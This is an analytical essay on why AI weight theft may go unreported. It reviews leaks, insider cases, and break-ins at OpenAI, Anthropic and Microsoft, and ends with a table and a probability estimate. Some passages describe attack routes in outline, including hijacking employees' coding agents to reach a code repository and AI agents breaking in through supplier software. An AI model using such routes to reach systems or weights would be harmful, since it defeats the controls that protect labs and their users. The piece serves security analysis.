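### Why a theft might never become public

RAND's experts said that most top state operations never become public, and RAND added that the groups behind the most advanced break-ins usually go unnoticed for years. It concluded that counting only detected attacks would underestimate how common and how feasible the advanced ones are. RAND also cited a 2013 Washington Post article, based on secret documents that Edward Snowden leaked, which reported that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

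A company may not be able to find out what happened on its own systems. The setting that turned off Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons on its human feedback platforms also turned off logging, according to The Next Web. Nobody could look for misuse afterward without going back to the raw conversations. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

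A spy who copies the weights and leaves has no reason to tell anyone, so this kind of theft is much less likely to become public than other kinds. When someone posts a model online for anyone to download, the leak is public from the start. Security researchers who break in to collect a reward tell the company, and often the press. Prosecutors publish their accusations when they charge an employee.

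### Two leaked models

RAND's 2024 count of "one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak is based on press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link for the files on a public forum. Meta chose which applicants to approve, but each approved researcher received a complete copy, and Meta could not control what they did with it. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits easily on a laptop's drive.

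In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and other users noticed that it behaved like Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer show where a copy came from but can't help recover it.

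Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in, which is presumably why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could still say there had been no confirmed theft. Perfect security in Mistral's own offices would not have prevented its leak, because the file was with a customer, where Mistral's controls didn't apply.

These leaks are good evidence that giving complete copies to outside organizations is risky, but weaker evidence about partner clouds. A researcher who downloaded LLaMA had an ordinary file, whereas a cloud company that runs Claude has its own security staff, contracts and a large business to lose. The leaks are more relevant to models installed on a customer's own premises, especially if the customer's staff can open the file.

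The people responsible also published what they had. If an employee of the same customer had secretly sold the file to a foreign government, Mistral might still not know about it.

### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to McConnell's account of the trial evidence in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), Ding moved more than 1,000 files out of Google's systems. The charges covered uploads to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the networks and supercomputers built from them. McConnell doesn't mention any model weights among the files.

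Ding used his normal login and approved tools, and Google apparently didn't act for many months. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* (2024) reports that, according to the indictment, he resigned on December 26, 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first uploads. McConnell writes that prosecutors credited Google with detecting and reporting unusual activity, though it may have done so only once it knew where to look.

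The indictment also alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at his office while he was in China, to make it look as if he was at work. This is relevant to two-person approval because a colleague seems to have helped him get around a check.

Ding could have uploaded model weights the same way he uploaded the files if his job had given him access to them and the network had no strict limit on outbound data. A limit strict enough to make stealing the weights take years would probably not have stopped him from taking the documents, because a thousand documents are small enough to upload in a few minutes without standing out.

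McConnell notes that the Justice Department has since announced an indictment in another insider case involving Google, which Google also reported. Google may have more disloyal employees than other AI companies, or it may be better at catching them, so a company with no known cases could be in a worse position than Google.

In the other insider case, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reported that prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in the room. OpenAI found the device on September 30, plugged into the back of a television. Security cameras had filmed him near the room about six times that month, although he wasn't authorized to enter it. He hasn't been convicted. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer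 data.

According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, the court filing describes regular contact between the engineer and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The engineer had also used an internal AI tool to learn which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia. This resembles the patient recruiting that Nevo described, though nobody has shown that the recruiter asked for the recording.

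Someone planting a recorder needs to get into the building but doesn't need permission to open any file, so a list of the employees who can read OpenAI's weights might not have included him. Recordings of executives can reveal plans, research ideas and perhaps details of the security system, but they can't capture two terabytes of weights.

### Break-ins from outside

In 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's systems and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to Reuters. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only internal Slack messaging channels that were open to the whole company. Both accounts could be true if employees discussed GPT-4 in those channels. OpenAI didn't announce the break-in, which became public when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

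Exactly how the intruder got into OpenAI isn't public, but the whole staff had access to company-wide channels, so any employee's account would have been enough to read them. After the break-in, Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members.

*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Hacktron researchers took less than 72 hours to get from a flaw in OpenAI's public community forum to the company's shared code repository. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they combined two serious flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those employees used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was connected to the repository and so gave the researchers access to it.

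The researchers then proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go. OpenAI says the repository holds no weights, but a thief might have gained more by changing the code than by reading it, since the software that loads and runs a model is also code. It's unclear from Plumb's account whether the researchers could have got a change into use without someone else's approval.

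A headcount doesn't include access paths like the Codex connection. Suppose each of Larkfield's 150 employees with access connects a coding agent that has the employee's own permissions. This doubles the access paths to 300 without adding any people, and the agents' permissions may stay active after the employees go home. An intruder who takes over an agent doesn't have to deceive the employee.

In October, the security startup Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's systems as part of the company's program that pays outside researchers for finding flaws. Cathedral's staff had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, information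 about salaries and job offers, and Slack messages.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it hadn't reached source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post article, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, who runs security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

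Both companies have an interest in how the break-in is described, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. But they seem to agree on the route. Anthropic's own software held up for several days, while a supplier's failed in less than a day. People who worry about the least secure operator would expect this. The break-in is also evidence for keeping systems separate, because access to the sales and personnel software apparently didn't give access to the weights.

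Some leaks involve no intruder. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a new model. Two security researchers had found them independently. The files belonged to the company's blog, and weights should be under much stricter control. Still, Anthropic had lost track of who could open some of its files, as happens with stray copies of weights.

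### A stolen key at a cloud company

The best-documented break-in at a company that hosts AI models is a 2023 attack on Microsoft email accounts, which was unrelated to AI. A hacking group linked to China got hold of a key that Microsoft used to sign the tokens its services accept as proof that someone has logged in. The hackers used the key to make valid tokens for other people's accounts and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations.

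The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, concluded in a 2024 review that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the hackers used it. A separate flaw let a key meant for personal accounts open government and business accounts as well. When the review came out, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

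These tokens worked regardless of how many data centers Microsoft had or how many staff its customers employed. One key opened mailboxes at many organizations, so this was a common-cause failure like those that dominated the earlier calculation. If a host's login system for model weights had a similar weakness, an intruder could reach every copy it protected.

The review also partly supports Habryka's guess that Microsoft's security was worse than that of Google or Amazon. The board found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. But its findings concern login systems in 2023, and Microsoft has had several years since then to improve them.

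The US State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did, because it had paid for more detailed records of who had opened its email. Anthropic couldn't detect a break-in this way on Bedrock, because it has no access to the logs there.

### Outsiders using a restricted Claude model

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a group of outsiders was regularly using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected companies because of its ability to find software flaws. The group was interested in unreleased AI models and said it had no harmful plans. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, one person had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work at an outside company, and information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment startup, helped the group guess the model's online location.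 Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the outside vendor's systems.

The Next Web describes a similar incident from Anthropic's August risk report. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. This may well be the incident Bloomberg reported, although the accounts of the method differ.

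Nobody took any weights, and an API key gives access only to a model's answers, so this was misuse and not theft. But the access came through outside companies with their own staff, and Anthropic didn't find it through its own monitoring. Containing the incident took only 90 minutes, but the model had been exposed for two weeks by then. If the flaw had given access to a weight file, a thief would have needed far less than two weeks to steal it.

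### Which count mattered in each case

Several of these cases fit more than one count, so the entries in the last column of the table are judgments. In that column, an outside organization with its own controls, such as a customer or supplier, counts as a separate security domain.

| Case | What got out | Did weights get out? | Count that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | The whole model | Yes | Copies given to outsiders |
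| Mistral, 2024 | A compressed version of a model | Yes | Security domains (a customer) |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and supercomputers | None reported | People with access |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Possibly conversations | OpenAI has seen no sign of it | People who can enter the building |
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Details of GPT-4 | No, by OpenAI's account | People with access (the whole staff) |
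| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Nothing known, though the code was within reach | No | Access paths, including coding agents |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Transcripts, salary data, messages | No, by Anthropic's account | Security domains (software suppliers) |
| Anthropic's blog files, 2026 | Close to 3,000 unpublished files | None reported | Stray copies |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Email of more than 500 people | No | Shared controls within one domain |
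| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | No | Security domains (vendors) and their staff |

None of the ten cases depended on the number of replicas or data centers. That is only weak evidence that these numbers don't matter, because a technician who stole a drive from a data center wouldn't announce it, and the company might assume the drive had gone missing during a repair.

The number of developers doesn't appear in the table either, although it may have contributed indirectly to some of these cases. Five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices told Reuters that some staff had come to believe managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the competition was too tense for AI leaders to give up speed for security. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim about competing labs. But employees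 had raised concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when there was much less competition, so competition can't be the whole explanation. And in August 2026, when competition was as strong as ever, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

There is no public evidence that anyone in these cases tried to take the weights and failed, so we can't conclude from the "no" entries that the weights were well protected. Hacktron stopped on purpose, the Mythos group wanted to use the model, and the engineer at OpenAI is accused of recording conversations.

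A single case can show that a route works. Ding's conviction is good evidence that an engineer at one of the world's richest technology companies could keep taking confidential AI files out of the company for a year, and the Mistral leak is good evidence that a customer's employee can put a developer's weights online. Ten cases can't show how common each route is, particularly when incidents on some routes are much more likely to become public than those on others.

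Suppose that over several years people openly leaked two models and spies stole weights 20 times, and each theft had a 5 percent chance of becoming public. There is a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) that none of the thefts would become public. The public record would then contain only the two leaks, as it does now and as it would if spies had stolen nothing.
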